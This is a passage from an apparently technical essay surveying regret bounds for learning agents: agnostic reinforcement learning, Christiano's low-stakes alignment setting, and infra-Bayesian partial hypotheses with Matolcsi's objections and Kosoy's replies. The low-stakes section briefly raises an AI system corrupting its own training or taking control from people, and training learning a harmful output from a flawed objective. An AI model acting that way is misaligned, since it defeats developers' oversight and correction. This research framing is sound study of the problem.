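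The number of rounds needed for testing grows with the number of policies. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of four steps, the agent chooses its first action before seeing anything, its second after one of 2 observations, its third after one of 4 observation sequences and its fourth after one of 8. A deterministic policy therefore specifies 15 choices, and there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, such policies. Testing each for one block of 5,000 rounds would take about 164 million rounds. With five steps, there are about two billion policies.

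If the agent could see what every policy would have earned, it could use exponential weights, and 32,768 experts would raise the bound over 10,000 rounds only from 152 to 228. In most reactive environments, however, the agent can't see what a policy would have earned without running it.

### How many trials a class of policies needs

Researchers in *agnostic reinforcement learning* study how many trials an agent needs to find a policy close to the best in a given class Π, without assuming that Π contains the best policy overall. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call realizability a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice. In their setting, each episode lasts H steps and then the environment restarts, so no mistake affects more than one episode.

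Let A be the number of actions, S the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode and |Π| the number of policies in a set Π. To come within ε of the best policy in Π, an agent can test every policy separately, which takes about |Π|/ε² episodes. It can also learn how each action works in each state, which takes about HSA/ε² episodes.

Its third option is to act at random and find out afterwards which policies would have made the same choices. Over four steps with two actions, a random episode agrees with any given policy one time in sixteen, so 1,600 random episodes include about 100 that are informative about any one of the 32,768 policies. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but in proportion to A^H, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. For thirty steps with two actions, only about one random episode in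 a billion agrees with a given policy.

For some policy classes, no algorithm can do much better than whichever of these methods needs the fewest episodes, a result that Jia and colleagues credit to earlier work. Other classes are far easier to learn, such as one in which each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. An agent needs only about H³/ε² episodes to find a good policy in this class, no matter how many states, and therefore policies, there are.

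To explain the difference, Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of a class of policies. They count the state-action pairs that the policies can reach at a given step in an environment without randomness. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all such environments. If a single reward could be at any of these pairs, the agent has to search them all. For the class in which each policy takes action 1 in only one state, the capacity is H + 1, which is 31 for thirty steps, compared with about a billion possible sequences of actions.

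With a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples required, up to a factor of about H log |Π|. Jia and colleagues show that the capacity is not enough without a simulator, by constructing a class for which the number of episodes required grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity and H.

In their construction, the agent faces a different combination lock in nearly every episode, and only some of the locks give a higher reward for the right sequence. A simulator would let the agent return to the same lock and try again. Their algorithm succeeds without a simulator if the policies also have a "sunflower" structure, meaning that every policy in the class behaves like one of a few core policies except on paths through a small number of states.

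Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a simulator may not help enough. In their first example, the policy class contains the best policy, and a distribution unknown to the agent gives each state at least half the probability with which any policy in the class visits it. Any deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with H.

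In a second example, the agent can start from a well-chosen distribution of states, but its policy class doesn't include the best policy. A quarter of the starting states are good, and another quarter are decoys, which the agent could never reach from the real start. From the remaining half, rewards are coin flips whatever the agent does. The right sequence of actions earns 1 from the good states and 0 from the decoys, so it averages 1/2 overall, the same as every wrong sequence. The agent therefore learns nothing from the restarts about which sequence is right, and it again needs exponentially many samples.

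An older algorithm, PSDP, works with such restarts if the class is *policy complete*. This means that for every policy in the class and every step, the class also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, given that the original policy is followed afterwards. Completeness implies realizability, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that PSDP can fail on a two-step problem if only realizability holds. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a weaker, average form of completeness is enough, with an extra loss that depends on how far the class falls short of it.

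These results show why a list of policies can be harder to learn from than a list of hypotheses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite an algorithm for an agent with a hypothesis that correctly gives the future reward of every action in every state. The algorithm needs only polynomially many samples if a good covering distribution exists and the agent has a simulator that can return to any state already seen. Each observation can be evidence against many of the agent's hypotheses. A policy contains no predictions, so the agent can judge it only by the rewards of episodes whose actions match it.

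More access to the environment can make up for weaker assumptions. If an agent can return to states it has seen and start from a suitable distribution over states, an algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues does nearly as well as the best policy in any given class, using polynomially many samples. This guarantee applies to environments with few hidden states, where each observation reveals the current state to anyone who can decode it. The agent doesn't need a decoder, and its class doesn't need to contain the best policy overall. The algorithm builds a small artificial environment in which every policy in the class earns nearly the same reward as in the real one, so it doesn't have to model the whole environment.

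Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, replace realizability with a condition on how easily the agent can improve its policy. Roughly, whenever a policy is much worse than the best in the class, some small change towards another policy in the class must improve it noticeably. If the class is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its policies is in the class, a polynomial number of samples is enough. One of their algorithms doesn't need convexity, but it must store every policy it has learned.

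Sherman and colleagues measured the quantities in their condition in several standard environments and found reasonable values. The guarantee still includes an error term for any failure of the condition, and more training doesn't remove that term.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano's formal version of the low-stakes problem also relies on gradual improvement instead of a model of the environment. An AI system receives inputs and produces outputs y₁, …, y_T, and its developers keep retraining it on new data. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model, one that acts as its developers would want, makes every later decision. The *stakes* ρ are the largest difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′) across all steps t and all pairs of outputs y and y′. The delay k is the number of steps before retraining on data from one decision can affect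 later decisions.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of the aligned model's. Ignoring the constant factor in the O, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the bound is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 10 per cent of the largest possible loss, and 10,000 over a million decisions, or 1 per cent. For the courier's depots, the first decision affects every later morning, so ρ is about T and the bound exceeds the most he could lose.

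The definition of Uₜ splits the total shortfall into separate decisions. Let V₀ be the total utility if the aligned model makes every decision, V₁ the utility if the AI system makes only the first, and so on up to V_T, where the system makes them all. Then

V₀ − V_T = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T).

The two utilities in each pair of brackets differ only in whether the system or the aligned model makes one decision. The earlier decisions are the same and the aligned model makes all the later ones, so each difference is how much worse the system's output at that step is than the aligned model's, as measured by Uₜ.

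This avoids the problem that external regret had with tit-for-tat. Suppose the aligned model always cooperates. If Ana defects once and the aligned model then takes over, she gains 1 point in that round but loses 3 in the next, when Ben retaliates. Each defection therefore lowers Uₜ by 2 points, except in the last round, where it raises Uₜ by 1. Defecting 10,000 times loses 19,997 points in total, which is the difference between 30,000 and 10,003. If the objective counted only the current round, defecting would always score higher.

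If the developers could compute Uₜ exactly, they could train the model by *gradient descent*. After each decision, this method changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces an estimate of its loss. Christiano considers the case k = 1 and thinks longer delays make little difference.

The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning its graph never lies below any of its tangents. Convexity ensures that whenever the model does worse than the aligned model, a small enough step moves its parameters closer to the aligned model's. The squared distance between the two sets of parameters can't fall below zero, which limits the total excess loss, much as the best expert's weight limited it for exponential weights. If the distance starts at D and the slope of the loss never exceeds G, a suitable step size keeps the total excess to at most DG√T.

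The bound holds however the inputs change over time. The model may do badly after a change, but it can adapt through retraining, and low stakes keep the harm from those mistakes small. To define and estimate Uₜ, Christiano also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random.

### An aligned model that training can find

The comparator in this proof is a particular aligned model M*, whose parameters must be among those the training process can choose. This requirement replaces realizability. If the training process can't choose any aligned model, the same proof bounds the shortfall from the best model it can choose, which may be much worse than an aligned one. M* only has to give good outputs on the inputs that arise, so it doesn't need to contain a correct model of the environment.

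For neural networks the loss isn't convex, so training may not find M* even if M* is in the class. It can settle on parameters that are better than any nearby ones but far worse than those of M*, just as a courier who adjusts his departure time in small steps may miss a much better time an hour earlier. The excess loss per decision then doesn't shrink, however low the stakes are.

Christiano accepts that the bound is hard to prove for neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold. He thinks failures of gradient descent should harm aligned and unaligned models alike, so he would settle for a comparison with the "best learnable model". He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method needs an explanation of why training can find M* about as easily as an unaligned model, and that this is nearly all the regret bound needs. He knew of no experiments that contradicted this picture.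 Sherman and colleagues' condition is a similar requirement for reinforcement learning that researchers can partly measure, but it doesn't establish that an aligned model is easy to find.

The comparator may also change as the system becomes more capable. Christiano would like to compare each version of the model with an aligned version of equal ability, and he expects methods similar to those for a fixed comparator to work. He would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks that would be harder to achieve.

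### Objections to the setting

One commenter on Christiano's essay objected to using the best learnable model as the standard, because the people or other systems that would otherwise do the work might outperform every model that training can find. A system could then have almost no regret by Christiano's measure and still perform worse than those alternatives. The objection is right about the theorem, since an agnostic guarantee only ensures performance close to that of the best model on its list. Developers would need separate evidence that the best learnable model was good enough.

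Another commenter worried that assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. In a related exchange, Christiano replied that the assumption is about the problem the developers face, so it doesn't cover dangers their own algorithm creates. He conceded that this answer is incomplete, because Uₜ depends on how they train the system. The setting also assumes that no AI system can quickly corrupt its training or take control from people, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to a method that made this possible.

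The largest gap is in the objective. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute Uₜ, since the best decision may depend on facts that become known only years later. He therefore aims only for the system to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time. But if the objective overrates some harmful output by 0.1 at every step, training may teach the system to produce that output and lose 0.1 per decision, or 1,000 over 10,000 decisions. The loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, as it did for the slightly wrong linear model.

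The commenter who worried about raising the stakes also pointed out that retraining moves the problem of unfamiliar situations from the model to the training signal. The model can adapt to new inputs after they arrive, but only if the objective already judges its outputs on those inputs correctly. This is compatible with the view of Christiano, who considers finding a good enough objective the main difficulty and would turn to the open questions about gradient descent only afterwards.

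## Infra-Bayesian agents with partial hypotheses

The guarantees of online learning require no hypothesis about the environment, but they only compare the learner with a fixed list of actions, policies or models. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed an agent that has hypotheses about the environment, each of which can leave parts of it unspecified. The agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

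### Hypotheses that leave something open

Suppose the courier believes that, on average, between 10 and 30 per cent of the parcels sent by the river road arrive late. He has no opinion about where in that range the rate lies, or whether it stays the same from day to day. A Bayesian would put a prior over the range, but an infra-Bayesian keeps the whole range and plans for the worst case in it, so he counts the river road's expected loss as 0.3.

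In general, such a belief is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. *Convex* means that the set contains every mixture of its members. If the courier thinks 10 and 30 per cent are both possible, he should also allow for a hidden coin flip that decides between them, which gives 20 per cent. Adding mixtures never changes the worst case, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between those of its parts. *Closed* means that the set includes its boundary, so a worst case exists.

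Economists call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian*, after Frank Knight, and statisticians study these sets under the name of imprecise probability. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy says the main novelty of her work with Appel was connecting this existing idea to the theory of learning agents.

A partial hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation for every history and action. An environment *satisfies* the hypothesis if its distribution is always in the set. The hypothesis therefore stands for a set of environments, including some that react to the agent and some that change without any pattern.

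Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't put a prior over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that any such prior averages out to a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts even about the parts the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. She says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because an agent can only compute forecasts of limited complexity. The partial hypothesis "every even bit is 0" can still be true when the odd bits follow no computable rule.

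### Regret against the worst case

Let L(π, e) be the normalised loss of policy π in environment e, and let Θ be a partial hypothesis, which is a set of environments. The regret of π against Θ is

R(π, Θ) = max L(π, e) − min max L(π′, e),

where each maximum is over the environments e in Θ and the minimum is over all policies π′. If Θ contains only one environment, this is ordinary regret. Otherwise the two maxima may come from different environments, because what is worst for one policy may be harmless for another.

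Infra-Bayesian texts attribute the worst case to an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and chooses the probabilities within the limits that Θ sets. Murphy may treat the agent well for a while if this teaches it something false that he can exploit later.

Learnability is defined as before, but with partial hypotheses instead of environments and this regret instead of ordinary regret. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the earlier theorems about countable classes still hold, with the same proofs. This includes the theorem about Bayes-optimal agents, which here minimise the weighted average of the worst-case losses under each partial hypothesis.

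In the simplest such class, which generalises bandits, the set of possible distributions depends only on the road the courier takes that day. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the expected loss never exceeds 0.4 by the river road or 0.6 by the hill road, whatever has happened before. Always taking the river road then gives the best worst-case loss, 0.4. The courier doesn't know that this hypothesis is true. As in an ordinary bandit, he takes the road with the lower average loss so far, except that he never stops trying the other, though he does so less and less often.

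Each river trip has an expected loss of at most 0.4, given everything that came before. By a version of the law of large numbers for such sequences, the river road's average loss eventually stays below 0.41. From then on, apart from trials, the courier takes the hill road only when its average is also below 0.41. Just before his most recent non-trial trip on each road, that road's average was below 0.41, so after the trip its total loss was at most 0.41 per trip plus 1. Later trials add at most 1 each, and they make up a shrinking share of all trips.

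The courier's long-run average loss is therefore at most 0.41. The same argument works for any figure above 0.4, so his regret goes to zero. It also works for any finite number of roads and for every hypothesis of this kind. Unlike the proof for explore-then-commit, it doesn't require a road's average to stay fixed.

The essay also reports a theorem by Kosoy about environments with finitely many states. In these environments, the current state and the agent's action determine a convex set of probability distributions over the next state, and Murphy chooses from that set. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if, under each of them, the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever Murphy does. This low-stakes condition is stricter than the ordinary one, because a route that Murphy can block doesn't count. The two depots are still unlearnable, because a complete environment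 is a partial hypothesis with one member.

### What the guarantee still assumes

Kosoy and Appel weaken realizability but don't remove it. The environment must still satisfy at least one partial hypothesis on the agent's list, and if the agent has a prior, that hypothesis must have positive weight. Adding the hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this requirement. But if that hypothesis allows the courier to lose 1 every day whatever he does, a guarantee based on it is useless.

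Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee holds for each. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the agent therefore does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It may still do much worse than it could have done.

The two roads that swapped their average losses on morning 601 show how large the difference can be. The hypothesis "neither road's expected loss ever exceeds 0.5" is true before and after the swap. After the swap, the explore-then-commit courier loses 0.5 a morning. This is the most the hypothesis allows, so he has no regret against it, even though he could have lost only 0.3 by changing roads. To measure his regret against 0.3, we would need to add a hypothesis with more detail about the swap to his list.

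### A bet against a predictor

In the next example, leaving part of its hypothesis unspecified protects the agent. Each round has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. An opponent chooses which question to ask. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline to bet. A correct bet wins £1.10 and a wrong one loses £1.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bets have no influence on which question he gets. Either answer seems equally likely to him, so he expects to win 5 pence a round on average, and he bets. But the opponent knows the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Whenever Bob would be wrong about at least one of them, the opponent asks that one. Bob would be right about both with a probability of only 1/4, so his expected result is

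¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475,

a loss of 47.5 pence a round.

Learning from his losses doesn't stop them. If he always bets on yes, he will notice that the answer is usually no. But once he starts betting on no, the opponent picks questions whose answer is yes. To stop losing, he would need a hypothesis in which the question depends on his own bet, but the diagonal argument limits how well he can model someone who is modelling him.

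Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that specifies the probabilities of the answers but leaves the opponent's choice open. For any pair of bets she might plan, the worst case is an expected loss of 47.5 pence. Declining always gives zero, so she declines, without having to predict the opponent's choice.

Her caution makes her miss a profit if she can flip a coin that the opponent can't predict. If she let the coin decide her bet, she would be right half the time whichever question came up, and would win 5 pence a round on average. Infra-Bayesian theory usually treats a random device as part of the environment, so Murphy may know or influence its outcome. This makes the theory suitable for environments that contain predictors, but it rules out a bet that would be profitable with a private coin.

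### The square-free lights again

A courier with low regret in every finite-state communicating environment could still waste every morning if the lights at his depot followed the square-free numbers. The lights have no effect on his losses, and a single partial hypothesis, "the lights can do anything", is enough to exclude this failure. Under this hypothesis, always taking the river road loses nothing. A courier who takes the hill road for as long as the pattern lasts loses 1 every morning in the worst case, because Murphy can make the lights follow the pattern. His regret is 1, so a policy that learns a class containing this hypothesis cannot fail this way, for this pattern or any other.

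The problem returns when the lights affect the loss. Suppose the hill road adds 0.1 to the day's loss, a green light adds 0.9 and a red light adds nothing. The pattern (green on square-free days, red on the others) and the courier's policy stay the same. Under "the lights can do anything", if Murphy tricked him by following the pattern, the average loss would be 0.608 × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.647, because about 60.8 per cent of days are square-free. Murphy does more harm by showing a green light every day, which makes the average loss 0.9. That breaks the pattern on the fourth day, and the courier then takes the river road for good. His policy is therefore as good as any other in the worst case, so the regret bound doesn't exclude it.

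Matolcsi found a partial hypothesis that does better, namely "every fourth and every ninth light is red, and the others can be any colour". It is true of the square-free pattern, since no multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free, and an environment with finitely many states can satisfy it. It guarantees a red light on

1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3

of all days. The true share of red lights is 1 − 6/π², or about 0.392.

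Under this hypothesis, a courier who always takes the river road loses at most 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6 a day. Against the courier with the odd policy, Murphy can either make all the other lights green, which breaks the pattern on day 25 and gives an average loss of 0.6, or follow the pattern to the end, which gives an average loss of 0.647. Following the pattern is now worse for the courier, so he has a regret of about 0.047 a day however long he works. A learner whose regret against this hypothesis goes to zero therefore can't follow the odd policy.

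The exclusion depends on how much loss the worse action adds. The hypothesis fails to account for the red lights on about 5.9% of days, such as days 25 and 50. To follow the pattern, Murphy has to give up green lights on those days, which reduces the loss he causes by 0.059 × 0.9, or about 0.053 a day. In return, he gets the courier to take the hill road, so he gains only if that road adds more than 0.053 to the daily loss. If it added 0.05, the failure would cause no regret. In Matolcsi's version, a bad observation adds a loss of 10 and the worse action adds 1, which is enough because 0.059 × 10 is less than 1.

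More detailed hypotheses can rule out less serious mistakes. If the hypothesis also specifies that every twenty-fifth light is red, it misses only 0.032 of days and the threshold falls to 0.029, but its pattern of fixed lights repeats every 900 days instead of every 36. Specifying every forty-ninth light as well lowers the threshold to 0.017 and lengthens the cycle to 44,100 days.

Even where the exclusion works, it is partial. With the original hypothesis and a cost of 0.1, a courier who took the hill road every second morning while the pattern lasted would lose about 0.597 a day. That is just under the guaranteed 0.6, so the regret bound allows this behavior.

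The false promises in Morse code can also deceive an infra-Bayesian. Matolcsi imagines a prior that favours hypotheses in which Murphy must announce a long run of good observations and then provide them. When the messages appear, the agent reasons that if Murphy were free to choose, he would have used his control over the lights to do more harm. It concludes that he must be bound to fulfil the promise. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, as it might for an ordinary Bayesian.

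### Good luck and the hot stove

Matolcsi's main objection is that unexplained good luck voids the guarantee. He describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent plans for the worst, so it isn't surprised when it rains and it stubs its toe. When the rain gives way to sunshine, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin are together worth more than an unburnt hand, so no adversary would have allowed both just to cause a burn. None of the agent's hypotheses explains this, and the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

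For example, suppose the only true hypothesis on the courier's list is that the hill road adds 0.1 and the lights can do anything, so the lowest average loss he can guarantee is 0.9. If nine out of ten lights are in fact red, he would lose 0.09 a day by the river road and 0.19 by the hill road. Both are far below 0.9, so he could take the hill road whenever most of the lights so far have been red and still satisfy the bound.

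An obvious fix is to add hypotheses about average luck, such as "the hill road adds 0.1, and the lights cost at most 0.1 a day on average". If one of these were true and close to the real average, Murphy could do only limited harm with the lights. Tricking the courier into taking the hill road would then benefit him, and a low-regret policy would have to guard against it.

But the hypothesis has to specify the period the average covers, as in "at most 20 of every 100 lights are green." If the lights come in longer and longer runs of red and green, some green run will eventually exceed any fixed period, so every hypothesis of this kind will be false.

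An average over the courier's whole discounted life would have to refer to γ, but the definition of learnability fixes the hypotheses before letting γ approach 1. Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a hypothesis that a stove burns people for a time and then turns things to gold. If the change comes after a fixed number of touches, a sufficiently patient agent can test the hypothesis in a small fraction of its effective lifetime, but if the number grows with that lifetime, the test can take half of it however patient the agent is. He sees no third way to define the average.

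In comments on the essay, Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as any learner must. She added that early chemists may also have looked foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring the stove, and he found it strange that the weather outside should cancel a guarantee about something the agent had learned.

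Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove. But a natural algorithm that satisfies the bound would resemble UCB and touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some hypothesis that was still plausible. She also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour. She calls a policy *robustly optimal* if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the environment contains a little random noise. Noise would make some lights red even in the worst case, so a courier who takes the hill road after every red light would do worse. Under "the lights can do anything", only the policy of always taking the river road is robustly optimal.

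She then found a flaw in her own proposal. "Taking the hill road turns the lights red" is a special case of "the lights can do anything", so both can be true, but they recommend different roads, so no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes learning about the stove, because touching it might always have some good effect elsewhere.

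This justifies an agent that occasionally tests the stove. A courier who takes the hill road on every lucky morning also satisfies the bound. Ruling him out would require an argument about the algorithm, as it did for a classical learner with an odd policy.

Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about how rich a prior an agent can have. Matolcsi thinks the hypotheses would need to describe the world in great detail, and he doubts anyone can show that a sufficient list would fit into an agent smaller than its environment. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists, though this has not yet been proved. She says a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time would almost work, and fails only because some problems are too hard to solve quickly. She also takes the success of deep learning across many fields as evidence that such a prior exists.

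### How fast an agent can learn partial hypotheses

The proof for the two roads gives no rate. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for certain classes that resemble linear bandits. She treats each round as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary, and measures regret against the game's value. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper extends this to a general theory. Regret over T rounds is T times the best worst-case per-round reward under a true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. An "action" can be a policy for a whole episode, after which the environment resets.

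The theory generalises the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for complete hypotheses. It measures how much regret the agent could incur under hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its current estimate. Suppose the courier carries one parcel a day and estimates that it arrives on time with probability 0.8 by the river road and 0.5 by the hill road. A rival hypothesis says that parcels always arrive on time by the hill road. If he never takes the hill road, he can't tell which hypothesis is right, and he could incur a regret of 0.2 a day forever without detecting it. If he takes it with probability p, he loses 0.3p a day on average when his estimate is right, but he also collects evidence in proportion to p.

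A number ε limits how far a rival hypothesis may differ from the estimate on the observations the agent actually makes. The average squared *Hellinger distance*, a standard distance between probability distributions, must be at most ε². Appel and Kosoy use a softer version of this limit, the *fuzzy* coefficient, in which a hypothesis that exceeds the limit still counts, but with less weight. For the courier's estimate and its rival, the best p is about 1.5ε, and the coefficient is about 0.9ε. If ε is 0.01, he should take the hill road about three times in 200 mornings, and the hidden regret is about 0.009 a day.

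For partial hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy replace the distance with a one-sided one. It is zero if the hypothesis allows the estimated probabilities, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearest probabilities that the hypothesis does allow. Their algorithm then has a regret of at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where dec(ε) is the largest fuzzy coefficient for any estimate, δ is the probability that the estimates fail, and α limits by how much they overstate the agent's rewards in total. The value of ε is √(β/T), where β limits the total squared distance between the estimates and any true hypothesis.

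The separate term α is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true partial hypothesis and still be too high. If the hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis.

To keep both kinds of error small, the algorithm computes its estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each partial hypothesis has a bettor that reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds are inconsistent with it. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the odds overstate the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Since no bettor's wealth can exceed that total, the errors that would enrich a bettor can't continue for long.

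For a finite list of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), which is close to its value for Bayesian updating with complete hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, a million rounds and a δ of one in a million, β is about 21 and α is about 6,900, or 0.007 per round.

Appel and Kosoy cite the *logical induction* of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues as an inspiration for their algorithm. Logical induction also uses a market of traders, to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

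They also prove a lower bound, but it doesn't match the upper bound. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). Together, the bounds still show that their algorithm keeps regret below some power of T smaller than 1 if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimates are available. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can do this.

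In the first of two special cases, robust linear bandits, the new regret bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, while the bound in Kosoy's thesis grows with the square of that number. Both bounds grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The second case is reinforcement learning over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, where an adversary chooses each transition from an unknown convex set. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the new one is of order H√(S³AT). Part of the improvement comes from assuming that an episode's total reward is at most about 1. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

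The new algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one could achieve regret of order √T. A reason to accept the worst-case standard in this setting is that, for some families of these environments, any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

### Predictions with several answers

The worst case depends on the agent's losses, so an infra-Bayesian agent's goals affect how it treats what it doesn't know. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies partial hypotheses without any reward. In each round, the learner predicts a set of possible labels. The prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

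Suppose the true hypothesis is that on Mondays a van goes to depot A or depot B. The prediction "A or B" is right every Monday. "A" is right only if the van goes there, and "A, B or C" is always wrong, because the hypothesis rules out C. The learner therefore can't avoid being wrong by making every prediction vague.

Kosoy proves that the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds either is bounded by a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The guarantee assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, although that hypothesis may leave most of the labels open. Kosoy hoped this framework would help learners build a model one part at a time, but she reports that her attempts to derive efficient algorithms for this haven't produced much so far.

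### A first implementation

An infra-Bayesian agent that runs on a computer has to update its beliefs, but applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a convex set can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can choose a ticket that pays £1 if a red or yellow ball is drawn, or one that pays £1 if a black or yellow ball is drawn. It plans to take the second because its worst-case chance of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the first.

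Someone then draws a ball and says that it isn't yellow. After the agent updates each distribution separately, the worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and zero for black, since there may be no black balls. The agent now prefers the first ticket, although it knew all along that it would face this choice.

Appel and Kosoy fix this by attaching a constant to each distribution, which represents what the plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out. If y balls are yellow, the constant is y/90 for either ticket. The first ticket is then worth (30 + y)/90, which is 1/3 at worst, and the second is worth (60 − y + y)/90, which is always 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Kosoy told Filan that the full theory uses more general objects than convex sets because updates need to be consistent.

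In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Azam and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for decisions that don't change the state of the environment. When they gave it only ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one experiment, an agent chooses between two actions. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second action, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round, even if the first action keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues call this correct because an adversary might be making the first action look attractive.

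However, the guarantee doesn't require such rigidity. Over 10,000 rounds, EXP3's average reward would come within about 0.03 of the better action's, so it would be at least 0.37 in the worst case. If the first action always gave a reward of 0.7 and the second 0.4, EXP3 would average at least 0.67, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still average 0.4.

Another test uses *Newcomb's problem*. An open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. When the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, the agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy at those accuracies. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test did not require it to learn anything.

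The last experiment most closely resembles the courier's fear of a bad road. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but in a "risky" world the second action occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves open which kind of world it is in. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior probability of only 1 per cent had a median regret of 610 and suffered the large loss in 65 per cent of runs.

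When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Avoiding the better action in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so the infra-Bayesian agent avoided it about 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

They call the over-optimistic Bayesian prior misspecified, but it gives risky worlds positive weight, so it satisfies realizability. The agent with this prior failed because one rare loss could outweigh everything else it earned, and it learned of the danger only when the loss occurred. The experiment therefore tests worst-case planning when the low-stakes condition fails. It does not test the case for which Kosoy and Appel designed the theory, in which every complete hypothesis is false.

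## Bounded inductive agents that test what hypotheses promise

An infra-Bayesian agent needs at least one true hypothesis about its environment, even if that hypothesis leaves most of the environment unspecified. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead use hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward, without describing the environment. The agent judges each hypothesis by whether the promised reward arrives.

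The theory's predecessor is logical induction. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities for unsettled mathematical statements as market prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.75, a trader can pay 75 pence for a share that is worth £1 if the statement is true. Traders are computer programs, and a trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a computable logical inductor exists for any process that gradually reveals which statements are true. The theorem doesn't assume that any trader has a true model. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of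 how much computation a reasoner needs.

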